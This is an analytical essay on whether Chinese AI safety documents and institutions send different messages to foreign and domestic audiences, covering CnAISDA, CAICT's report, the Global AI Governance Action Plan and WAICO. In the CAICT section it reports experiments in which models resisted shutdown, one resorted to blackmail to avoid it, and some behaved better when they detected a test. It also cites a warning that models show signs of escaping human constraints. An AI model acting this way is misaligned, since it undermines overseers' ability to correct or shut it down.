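*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes it hard to translate. In its *Translation* (2019) of AIIA's 2019 draft pledge, the American think tank New America kept both meanings by writing "secure/safe and controllable". Chinese writers have the opposite problem, because *anquan* translates both English words. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a Chinese report on AI safety governance, describes how Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, but gives the new name, "AI Security Institute", only in English. Both names would naturally be translated the same way, so a Chinese translation would not have shown what changed.

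The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", which explains most of the switching between the two in the English pledge. The translators generally used "security" for data and infrastructure and "safety" for models, as an English-speaking engineer would. In 2025 an editor seems to have added whichever word was missing. In the 2024 version, companies form teams for "safety governance", a fair translation of 安全治理. In the 2025 version, the teams handle "safety, security and governance", which wrongly suggests three separate jobs.

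The word order would also be surprising if the editor had been trying to please foreign AI safety researchers. "Safety and security measures" in the 2024 preamble became "security and safety measures" in the 2025 preamble, which puts "security", the word that matters less to those researchers, first. The new title also puts "security" first. Commitments 5 and 6 still start with "safety", and this inconsistency looks more like uneven editing than a plan.

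But the double meaning of *anquan* can't explain the preamble's "international community", the order of CnAISDA's name or the thresholds, because none of these depends on how someone translates the word.

Stock official phrases explain some of the others. Three of the English additions have equivalents in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, though not in their own Chinese texts: 巨大机遇 ("huge opportunities"), 复杂挑战 ("complex challenges") and 操纵舆论 ("manipulate public opinion"), which comes directly before "spread false information". Someone who knew the Initiative well could easily have added the missing half of a familiar pair. The Initiative was still in circulation more than two years later, when China submitted it to a UN science and technology panel with its opening paragraph unchanged (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025).

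The Initiative also makes it harder to read "manipulation of public opinion" as a concession to Western worries about Chinese propaganda. In the original passage, China opposes using technological superiority to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs, which is an old Chinese complaint about more powerful states. CnAISDA's English version repeats part of the complaint without saying who is manipulating opinion, so a British reader and a Chinese diplomat might both agree with it while thinking of different culprits.

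Stock phrases explain less about the early-warning thresholds. "Early warning" is conventional. The Politburo's summary of April 2025 used a similar term, and MIRI quotes Xi calling for "early warning and emergency response systems" in 2026. This explains why the Chinese version of the initiative has only 预警 (early warning), but not why the English has "thresholds". A likely source is the founders' contact with foreign scientists. Andrew Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, and Xue Lan signed two of its first three statements. People who had discussed these risks in English might use the more technical term when writing in English.

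Some changes look like just translators' habits. "Rigorously" and "pressing" in the pledge add emphasis without adding a duty. The English also contains plain mistakes, such as "Inform potential risks to the public" in Commitment 5. In the Paris initiative, "AI-developing nations" could easily mean countries that are building AI, but the Chinese means developing countries. The initiative was meant to win over these countries, among others, so a team that had weighed every English word for its effect abroad would probably have caught the error. But clumsy English is common even in documents written entirely for foreigners, so these mistakes are only weak evidence against signalling.

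The reversed name is the hardest difference to attribute to translation, because a literal English version already existed and the founders used another. The "international community" phrase is the next hardest, because it remained after an edit that corrected smaller points. Both suggest that the people responsible for the English thought about how foreigners would see them. Neither difference changes what a Chinese company has to do. Readers looking for differences also tend to remember the few that fit a theory and forget the long passages that match.

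### Governance Framework 2.0

TC260 issued version 2.0 of its framework as a single bilingual file, with the English translation after the Chinese, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The committee's most visible translation choice was to keep "Safety" in the title. Liza Mark, a lawyer, used "Security" for the same Chinese title when she described version 1.0 in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024).

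| | Chinese | Literal translation | English used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's own field | 网络安全 | network *anquan* | "Cybersecurity" |
| Title, in TC260's English | 人工智能安全治理框架 | AI *anquan* governance framework | "AI Safety Governance Framework" |
| Title, in Mark's English | 人工智能安全治理框架 | AI *anquan* governance framework | "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" |

The word "safety" in the title is poor evidence that the committee was trying to impress foreigners. It is the term foreign AI researchers know, and a cybersecurity committee might have been expected to prefer "security". But "safety" also suits a document that covers unreliable models and loss of human control as well as hacking.

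The 2025 pledge shows that the Chinese and English texts can differ even when they are printed in one file. The order of the framework's file suggests that the Chinese is the original. This makes the framework easier to interpret than the Paris initiative, because if the English contained a promise that the Chinese lacked, a translator or editor would most likely have added it.

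## Was the same message given to readers and officials at home?

An organisation can publish the same text in two languages but promote only one version. CnAISDA promoted itself mostly in English in its first months, while CAICT was still promoting the Commitments to Chinese companies more than a year after their release.

### CnAISDA's publicity

On 6 February 2025, five days before the Paris launch, DigiChina reported that the association's website was only in English and had many broken links. DigiChina found only a few references to the association on Chinese social media. That month, Fu Ying introduced the association to English-language readers in the South China Morning Post. Singer and colleagues found supporters calling it "China's version of an AI Safety Institute" in her article and at an in-person event. In October, AI Frontiers reported that the association still had no Chinese-language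 website.

The lack of a Chinese site is fairly good evidence that the founders meant the association to address foreign audiences. A Chinese page would have cost them almost nothing, and they would have needed one if they wanted Chinese developers to consult the association. But it is weaker evidence that their ideas were meant for foreigners, because Tsinghua, CAICT and the other members could publicise those ideas through their own Chinese channels.

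The shortage of social media posts is weak evidence too. DigiChina searched before the launch, when there was very little about the association in English either, and did not describe its search method. When the launch took place a few days later, Weibo, Sohu and iFeng carried it live.

Fu's remarks in Paris allow a more direct comparison, because her centre at Tsinghua published them in both languages. In the English account, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she told foreign listeners that most people in China think about AI safety on two levels. She began with the use of AI in finance, healthcare and city management, where problems had already appeared and regulators needed to act. She then discussed the risks of AI's further development, including artificial general intelligence. A speaker trying to persuade foreigners that China was alarmed about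 runaway AI would probably have discussed those risks first.

Fu also said that the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, had received "much attention in China". Bengio was on the same panel, so Fu may have said this partly out of politeness.

The association reached more people at home through its Shanghai sessions in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing for the first time about topics such as the technical verification of AI agreements and the systemic risks of AI agents. The conference had previously been almost entirely domestic, so many of these listeners were presumably Chinese.

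### Publicity for the Commitments

CAICT publicised the 2025 Commitments Framework in Chinese from the start. Its notice reached security specialists through 安全内参, and the technology site IT之家 published much the same account on 30 July. IT之家 included the text of the pledge and reported that CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice. CAICT also promised to contribute "Chinese wisdom" to global governance, a stock phrase that flatters Chinese readers more than foreign ones.

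The article opened with the session in Shanghai and named the four Turing Award winners who attended. The three from abroad were also useful to CAICT at home, because a Chinese company may take a pledge more seriously if famous foreign scientists attended its release. Foreign attention can therefore be part of a message to Chinese readers.

IT之家's account on the portal NetEase carried the same article. Counting the one on 安全内参, at least three copies of the full pledge appeared on Chinese sites, but they all seem to derive from one CAICT notice. They are therefore evidence that CAICT wanted Chinese readers to see the text, but not evidence of independent editorial interest in it.

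The table gives examples of publicity for each group of documents, not a count. The examples differ greatly in how many people they reached.

| Document | Publicity in Chinese | Publicity in English |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign ministry's text | Foreign ministry's text; China Daily and Global Times |
| TC260's three frameworks | Launches at Cybersecurity Week; state broadcaster's guide to version 3.0 | TC260's own English text; Xinhua and China Daily |
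| 2024 Commitments | CAICT's report of January 2026 | Wei Liang's talk in Paris |
| CnAISDA and its Paris initiative | Live streams on Weibo, Sohu and iFeng; Tsinghua's account of Fu's remarks | Website; CGTN's live stream; Fu's newspaper article |
| 2025 Commitments Framework | 安全内参, IT之家 and NetEase | English text under the Chinese; CGTN's stream of the plenary |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | World AI Conference's release | Foreign ministry's full text the same day |
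| Ethics-Safety Guidelines | TC260's text | World Internet Conference's report |
| AI cooperation and development action plan, July 2026 | Industry bulletin | Shanghai government's summary |

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its technical reports in English, but AI researchers in most countries also publish in English, so the language is weak evidence about the intended audience.

None of the other issuers relied on English as heavily as CnAISDA. TC260, with its launches at Cybersecurity Week, is at the opposite end.

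### What CAICT told Chinese industry

CAICT wrote its January 2026 report on AI safety governance for Chinese companies. It thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a state bank, a coal research institute and two telecoms operators, among others, for their help. One chapter covers practice in finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms. For example, CAICT says a model that schedules work in a mine should give a confidence level, and its decisions should pass a second check against built-in safety rules.

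CAICT argues that the focus of global governance has moved from broad risks to specific ones that hold back industrial use, and that governments have moved from debating principles to working out how to enforce rules and evaluate systems. As evidence, it notes that France called its summit an "action" summit instead of a "safety" summit, and that the European Commission proposed postponing the full application of the EU's AI Act until 2028. It also interprets the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute as a move from broad risks to practical applications.

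This account is selective. Britain's institute still tests models for dangerous abilities under its new name. CAICT itself reports that Chinese and foreign scientists warned of catastrophic risks in Venice in 2024 and called for "red lines" on AI behaviour in Shanghai in 2025.

The account also suits CAICT's own work, which is more useful to companies worried about faulty output than to those worried about human extinction. CAICT runs a safety benchmark with more than a million test items and a database of AI vulnerabilities, and it is leading work on an industry standard for risk management.

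CAICT told Chinese companies about the more alarming research as well as about faulty output. Telling them only about faulty output while telling foreigners about catastrophe would have been strong evidence of two separate messages. CAICT described one experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in as many as 84% of runs to prevent a shutdown. It also warned that some models behave better when they detect a test.

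The difference is in the proportions. In its outlook, CAICT first sets out four priorities for the short and medium term:

- tracing AI-generated content to its source
- making AI decisions easier to explain
- better management inside companies
- safety tests for particular industries

Only the last paragraph is about the distant future, when AI might surpass human intelligence or even become self-aware. CAICT considers it very uncertain whether such a system would act in line with humanity's core interests. An engineer who read the whole report would learn about this danger, but one looking for things to do in 2026 could easily skip it.

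CAICT promotes the pledges twice in the report, saying that 22 companies have signed the 2024 Commitments and showing the website where 18 of them disclosed what they were doing. Both passages focus on the original six promises. CAICT gives one sentence to the 2025 version, which adds a seventh promise on international cooperation. This would be consistent with CAICT using the six practical promises to guide companies at home and adding the seventh mainly for partners abroad. However, the companies published their disclosures in the same month as the revision, so CAICT may simply have reported on the version they had used.

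The report also gives Chinese readers a weak version of the Seoul Commitments. CAICT describes the signatories as promising to complete specified tests before release, but leaves out their promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. The general idea does appear later in the report, where CAICT explains that OpenAI's rules allow it to deploy only models rated medium risk or lower.

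### Did the message reach domestic policy?

Instructions to Chinese officials are better evidence than press coverage, because Party leaders have little reason to include an idea in those instructions if they want only foreigners to hear it.

The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024 called for what AI Frontiers translates as an "AI safety supervision system". The leadership had therefore asked for oversight at home five months before the 2024 Commitments and seven months before CnAISDA's launch. But the instruction is ambiguous because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. An official could have carried it out by tightening controls on political content or hacking, without testing whether a model could escape human control.

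The Politburo's April 2025 study session was more specific about what oversight should include. Singer and colleagues thought a recent speech by Xi Jinping suggested that CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership's thinking and laying a foundation for regulation. The timing fits, since the session took place two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris. However, the leaders hear from many advisers, and several of CnAISDA's experts were already advising the government.

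In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which instruct officials to spread AI throughout the economy and society. As CAICT summarises them, they also call for stronger safety capabilities and "agile" governance involving many parties. CAICT compares the policy to a flywheel, in which innovation leads to use and use leads to more innovation, with safety as a core that must be built in. An official carrying out the opinions would probably see safety as a condition for adopting AI, and adoption as the main task.

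In November 2026 the planning ministry promised faster legislation, which the Politburo had also called for at its study session. The ministry made this promise to the Chinese companies that would have to obey the law. If the promised law requires developers to control dangerous abilities, it will be the best evidence so far that the warnings were also meant for people at home.

Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks of AI in a September 2026 essay, including the threat to the security of China's political regime. British and American safety institutes don't test models for threats to Communist Party rule, so Chen is unlikely to have included this risk for their benefit.

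That month, the government also dismissed a new round of warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Many foreigners who fear extinction wanted AI development to slow down. Chinese officials' rejection of this main demand makes it less likely that China's warnings were mainly meant to please them.

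### The extinction debate in the Chinese press

Chinese readers could read the argument about extinction in their own press. On 9 January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation with Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper introduced Zeng by his posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his Beijing institute. He was also on CnAISDA's list of experts, so the association's ideas could reach a large domestic audience without its name being mentioned.

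In June, the theory journal *Hongqi Wengao* published a very different view. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that AI is a new tool of production with no will, values or moral responsibility of its own, and that the panic about machines replacing humans is a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgments. The website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, republished the article. The editors presented it as one of three experts' views for readers to consider, so it was not an official ruling.

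The state press also reported American warnings. On 10 September, the Global Times reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. Guangming Online carried the report, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. This coverage shows that Chinese newspapers could discuss the subject, though not that they agreed with the warnings.

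### The warning in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi* itself published a warning about human survival on 16 November 2026. Party officials read the journal to learn the leadership's thinking, so a statement there carries more political weight than the same words from a professor.

Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay listed this risk after deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, but called it even more alarming.

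The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet matters more than the language, because CnAISDA had already used the Chinese words for "catastrophic or existential risks" in Paris 21 months earlier, in a document that few people in China may have read. Officials could now find the same concern in a journal they had a professional reason to follow.

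The *Qiushi* article is strong evidence against the idea that Chinese institutions reserve talk of human extinction for foreigners. If the leadership had wanted only foreigners to hear it, it would have been very unlikely to appear in *Qiushi*. But the article is much weaker evidence about earlier documents. It dates from late 2026, so it can't show whom CnAISDA's founders had in mind in February 2025, because the technology, and perhaps the leadership's view of it, changed a good deal in between.

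As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. The translation of 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain. English-speaking researchers use the phrase for a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, but some Chinese readers take the Chinese term more loosely, as a burst of progress. The reference to human survival is clear under either reading.

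Most of the essay is instead about unequal access to AI and how countries should cooperate. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. Qing Yuan recommends working through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay does not call for slower AI development, and Qing Yuan asks governments to leave industry enough room to experiment.

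The essay uses the danger to human survival to argue that no country can manage AI alone. An official reading it would learn why China wants more international cooperation, but not what to check when a Chinese company trains its next model. So even in a domestic journal, the extinction warning served partly to support China's foreign policy.

Qing Yuan calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. A Politburo study session called for the same measures in April 2025, so the journal was linking an existing domestic policy to the threat to human survival.

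The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, which could suggest it was aimed at foreign readers. American officials and analysts watch *Qiushi*, and a warning to Chinese officials may impress them more than one addressed to foreigners. The journal comes out twice a month, so an issue was due that day anyway, but the editors could still have picked this essay with the meeting in mind.

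The journal reused parts of the essay after the meeting, which is some evidence of a domestic purpose. On 27 November its website republished the survival warning in a shorter Chinese article on the challenges of governing AI, and the call for human control in a companion article on solutions. Neither article includes the middle of the essay, which contains the complaint about export controls. The journal would have had little reason to repeat the warning eight days later if it had been meant only for the talks with Trump.

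Chinese experts had not settled on one view of the danger. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of calls to slow down but did not reject them outright. Officials pushed back harder against these calls. The public position was therefore much the same at home and abroad: AI may be extremely dangerous, but China should keep developing it.

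### What would a proper count of coverage need?

These examples show that Chinese readers and officials could learn about the risks, but not how often they did. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count comparing Chinese and English coverage of the documents. Singer and colleagues surveyed Chinese media to explain how CnAISDA came about, not to measure its publicity.

A useful count would use a list of outlets chosen before anyone looked at the results. It would separate Chinese state media for domestic readers, Chinese state media for foreign readers, commercial Chinese media and independent foreign media. An article in China Daily is evidence of what Chinese institutions want foreigners to read, whereas an article in a British newspaper may only show what interested its editor.

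The article counts in both languages also need to cover the same dates, such as from 30 days before each release to 90 days after it. DigiChina's search for CnAISDA before its launch would cover only the beginning of that period.

Choosing search terms is harder. CnAISDA's Chinese name has 15 characters, and IT之家 shortened it to 研究网络 ("research network") after the first mention. A search for the full name would miss articles that use only a shorter form, but a search for the short form would return thousands of articles about other networks. Both searches would miss the People's Daily interview if the text never named the association. The analyst would need to search separately for the names of documents and institutions and for ideas such as loss of control and human extinction.

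Raw totals can also mislead, because the Chinese press publishes an enormous amount about AI. Suppose a search finds 30 Chinese articles about a pledge among 60,000 on AI, and 12 English articles among 8,000. (These numbers are invented.)

Chinese: 30 ÷ 60,000 = 0.5 articles per 1,000

English: 12 ÷ 8,000 = 1.5 articles per 1,000

More articles about the pledge appeared in Chinese, so a determined reader could probably find more about it in that language. But the pledge got a larger share of the attention in English, so an ordinary reader of English was probably more likely to notice it.

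Reprints belong in a separate column. Counting the IT之家 article and its NetEase copy as two independent reports would overstate editors' interest, but ignoring the copy would understate how many people might have seen the text. Audience figures would help if the platforms provided reliable ones.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. If one search engine finds 40 original articles, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is

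40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together, the two searches found 50 different articles, and about 10 more are probably missing. This estimate assumes that an article's chance of appearing in one search doesn't depend on whether it appeared in the other. Popular articles are easier to find in both, which makes the estimate too low.

Neither search can find deleted posts. Censors may remove a post about human extinction, but authors also delete old posts and companies close websites, so a missing page does not prove censorship. The only good solution is to save copies every day from the moment of release and record which ones disappear. Anyone who started now could do this for the coming AI law, but posts about the Paris launch that disappeared before anyone saved them cannot be recovered.

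## Whom does the Global AI Governance Action Plan address?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan addresses "all parties" and gives no task to any particular Chinese agency. The word "China" does not appear in the preamble or the 13 points of the full text on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Point | Subject | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seizing the opportunities of AI | Governments, international organisations, companies, research institutions, social organisations, citizens |
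| 2 | Innovation | Nobody named, though policy coordination implies governments |
| 3 | AI across industries | Nobody named |
| 4 | Digital infrastructure | Nobody named |
| 5 | Open-source ecosystem | Governments, industry, academia |
| 6 | Data | Nobody named |
| 7 | Energy and environment | Nobody named |
| 8 | Technical standards | National standards bodies, three international ones, industry |
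| 9 | AI in public services | Public bodies in all countries |
| 10 | Safety governance | Nobody named |
| 11 | UN agreements on digital policy | The United Nations as "main channel" |
| 12 | Capacity building | Countries that lead in AI |
| 13 | Governance platforms | Companies, think tanks, international forums |

The Global AI Governance Action Plan does not specify who should act in six of its points, including the one on safety. This is less noticeable in Xinhua's Chinese text because Chinese sentences can omit the subject. The English translators had to supply one and wrote "we need to" 26 times, including six times in the point on safety. The plan was issued in the name of a conference, so it is hard to tell who "we" refers to.

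The Global AI Governance Action Plan is clearer about who should benefit. Point 4 aims to help the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) gain real access to AI. Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. China is one of those leading countries, so a Kenyan official could read this as an offer of Chinese help. An American official might read it as criticism of the United States.

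### The safety provisions

Most of the Action Plan's safety provisions are in point 10. The plan calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI for risks, and "categorized and tiered" management, which usually means stricter rules for more dangerous systems. It also proposes making AI easier to interpret and finding ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. The Chinese version calls for mechanisms for 威胁信息共享 ("threat-information sharing"), as in cybersecurity, where companies and agencies warn one another about new attacks.

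Three more provisions are scattered through the other points:

- technical safety guidelines for open-source communities (point 5)
- regular safety assessments of the AI used in public services (point 9)
- platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety evaluations (point 12)

Mutual recognition could, for example, let Indonesian regulators accept a Chinese laboratory's tests instead of paying to repeat them, and Chinese developers could then sell in Indonesia more easily. But the two countries would first have to agree on what to test, what counts as a pass and which laboratories to trust, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan settles none of these questions.

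A word count of the English version shows how much space each subject gets.

| Main subject | Points | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, supplying and using AI | 1–7, 9, 12 | About 910 | 64% |
| Standards, the UN and governance platforms | 8, 11, 13 | About 340 | 24% |
| Safety governance | 10 | About 160 | 12% |

Adding the three scattered provisions raises safety's share of the plan to about 14%. This measure is rough, because a short clause can matter more than a long one. The safety point is the longest of the 13, so the drafters did not treat safety as an afterthought, but they gave far more of the plan to spreading AI than to restraining it.

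A commentary in China Daily (2025) welcomed this emphasis, arguing that the plan's most profound contribution was to treat AI as a strategic resource for global development. It said that aligning AI with development goals "sits at the center" of the plan's six principles. Safety and controllability come next among the principles.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan names few specific dangers. It mentions misuse, bias and poor data protection, but not biological weapons, AI that escapes human control, or human extinction. CnAISDA had raised catastrophic and existential risks in Paris only five months earlier, and the plan would probably have done the same if it were meant mainly to impress foreign AI safety researchers.

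### Why the issuer matters

The World AI Conference issued the plan under its own name, and readers disagreed about what kind of document it was. Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it as a Chinese government announcement that is "under deliberation". In *Toward a Shared Future* (2025), the Kenyan journalist Eric Biegon reported the "adoption" of a plan that China had led with extensive international participation. China Daily's commentary called it "jointly initiated by China and global partners".

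The foreign ministry wrote only that the conference "published" the plan. The plan lists no signatories and mentions no vote. A foreign minister who attended the opening ceremony may therefore not have agreed to the plan, even if the conference "adopted" it.

This ambiguity helps Beijing because a plan from an international gathering sounds less self-interested than one from the Chinese government, and other countries can support its aims without appearing to follow China. But it leaves nobody responsible for carrying out the plan, which is partly why Concordia AI doubted its practical effect. An issuer also can't tie its hands, in Fearon's sense, unless others can identify it.

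The plan also has no deadlines, unlike the Seoul Commitments, so outsiders have no date by which to judge whether anyone has done what it asks. At most, it calls for the "early operation" of two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

Chinese diplomats did distribute the plan. On 30 July 2025 Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, asked the secretary-general to circulate it as a General Assembly document. In his letter (*Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025, the UN's Spanish edition), Fu presented the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. He described it as a plan published at the conference, without calling it China's. The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf (2025) posted the English text the same day.

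China also published the plan for domestic readers. Xinhua's Chinese text is time-stamped 12:54 on 26 July, according to a translation published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That was 11 hours before the time stamp on the foreign ministry's English version. But the plan contains a request for foreign governments' support at the UN and no instructions for Chinese regulators.

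### Was it a reply to the White House?

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July, three days before China released its plan. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Graham Brookie wrote that the timing was "no coincidence" and that both governments were targeting the same global audience. Kenton Thibaut wrote in the same article that the Chinese plan built on a strategy China had pursued for years.

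The two documents are less alike than their titles suggest. The American plan has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to White & Case's *White House unveils comprehensive AI strategy* (2025). It mainly assigns tasks to the American government. It also addresses safety, including interpretability research, evaluations of AI systems and protection against biological threats, according to AGORA's summary.

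| | White House plan | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | US government | World AI Conference |
| Main addressee | US federal agencies | "All parties" |
| Approach abroad | Export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence | Share AI with developing countries and work through the UN |
| Safety measures include | Evaluations, interpretability, biosecurity | Risk tests, threat-information sharing, mutual recognition of evaluations |

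The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is a closer Chinese counterpart to the White House plan because it also sets tasks for officials at home. Comparing the two plans released that July therefore makes China look more cooperative than comparing two domestic strategies would.

Getting several Chinese ministries to agree on a text about energy, data, standards and the UN would usually take more than three days, and somebody also had to translate the plan. The text itself is short enough for officials to have written in that time, since its 13 points run to only about 1,400 words in English.

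Stronger evidence is that much of the wording dates from 2023. Point 1 lists governments, international organisations, companies, research institutions, social organisations and individual citizens, in the same order as the foreign ministry's Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. That text also calls for a governance framework with "broad consensus" and for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, all of which recur in the 2025 plan. The drafters evidently worked from the Initiative, so these passages could not have come from an American document written later.

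Officials could still have added a phrase or two after reading the American plan. The call in point 2 to "reduce and remove technology barriers" could be one, because the White House wanted tighter export controls. But China had complained about such barriers for years, so it could have included the phrase without seeing the American plan.

Chinese officials could have prepared the plan as a reply to the American one without seeing the final text, since they knew its deadline in advance and the Trump administration's general views were well known. But the conference was due to open on 26 July anyway, and they would have wanted something to announce there even if the White House had missed its deadline.

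American officials were also responding to the Chinese diplomatic campaign that the Global AI Governance Action Plan continued. The international part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* includes the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes the American plan's instruction to "leverage the U.S. position in international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies". Each plan was therefore partly about the other country, though neither was a reply to the other document.

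Premier Li Qiang's speech is more likely to contain a quick response, because a speechwriter can change a paragraph overnight. Li warned delegates about an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The warning sounds like a response to an American plan to export American AI, but Li could equally have been continuing the older complaint.

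### From a proposal to an organisation

Li used the same speech to propose the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). His audience included more than 1,000 senior representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations, China Daily reported. He called AI governance fragmented and asked countries to coordinate on AI development and security, according to Reuters (2025). Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that Li also said China was willing to offer more "Chinese solutions".

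WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025) lists his three suggestions, in order, as wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance.

The Action Plan does not mention WAICO, though both came out on the same day. The drafters may have finished before the leadership decided to announce the organisation, or thought it odd for a conference to endorse a government's proposal. The Action Plan also says the UN should be the main channel for digital governance, which is in slight tension with a new organisation in Shanghai.

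On 1 November 2025 Xi Jinping promoted the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders at their APEC meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, published in June 2026, mentions his appearance there. The centre, at Fudan University, was one of the initiatives launched at the 2025 conference.

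According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, the countries that signed the founding agreement in mid-July 2026 included Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries, as well as the larger members named earlier. CCTV News reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

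China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and WAICO had 38 founding members. Xinhua quoted him as saying that China would now work to get the organisation running. More than 15 months after Li's speech, WAICO had a treaty and a headquarters city but was still being set up.

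Ratifying a treaty is a bigger commitment than publishing a plan. China has accepted obligations, it will probably pay much of the costs as host, and a failed organisation in Shanghai would embarrass the leaders who promoted it. This makes China's wish to lead an international AI body very credible, but it is much weaker evidence of how worried China is about dangerous AI.

### Does safety have any weight in WAICO?

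Safety is among WAICO's stated aims. In its account of the signing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) wrote that the organisation would guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry described WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, so it is not part of the UN.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), gives a fuller summary. The RCC coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, and six of WAICO's first members belong to it.

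| WAICO's objectives | WAICO's main functions |
|---|---|
| Expand international cooperation on AI | Harmonise technical standards |
| Increase access to AI technology and services | Make different systems work together |
| Promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI | Support an open-source ecosystem |

The first column includes safety, but no function in the second is specifically for it. WAICO could still work on safety through technical standards, for example by agreeing on how to test a medical chatbot. But none of these functions gives it the power to inspect a laboratory, investigate an accident or delay a dangerous model. An organisation built mainly to prevent catastrophes would need some way to find out what developers were doing.

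Without the United States as a member, WAICO could help Tanzania choose a safe AI system for its hospitals, but it could do little about an accident at a laboratory in California.

Xi's speech at the 2026 conference had a similar balance. In Xinhua's English *Full text* (2026), he made four main points, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he repeated the measures from the Politburo's 2025 study session and said that AI must always remain under human control. He then criticised countries that overstretch the idea of national security, a familiar complaint about export controls.

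His new promises concerned development. Besides the 5,000 training places, he offered to set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. Flood warnings can save many lives, but providing them does not address whether the AI behind them is dangerous.

At the end of the speech, Xi returned to the subject of runaway AI, saying in the Chinese text that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to "prevent loss of control" (防范失控). Both foreign guests and Chinese officials heard this from the country's most powerful politician. But the statement was a general principle, whereas the training places had a specified number and a five-year schedule.

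The English translation gives safety slightly more prominence than the Chinese original in one passage. In Chinese, Xi used the stock phrase about giving equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重). The English version reads "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which is mild evidence that the translators had foreign worries about safety in mind.

### A message or a working agenda?

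In the same speech, Xi listed China's contributions to global AI governance: his 2023 Initiative, a UN resolution, a capacity-building plan, an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative and WAICO. He left the Action Plan off the list. That would be surprising if the plan were the agenda Chinese institutions were working from, although Xi may have preferred to list items that carried the government's own name.

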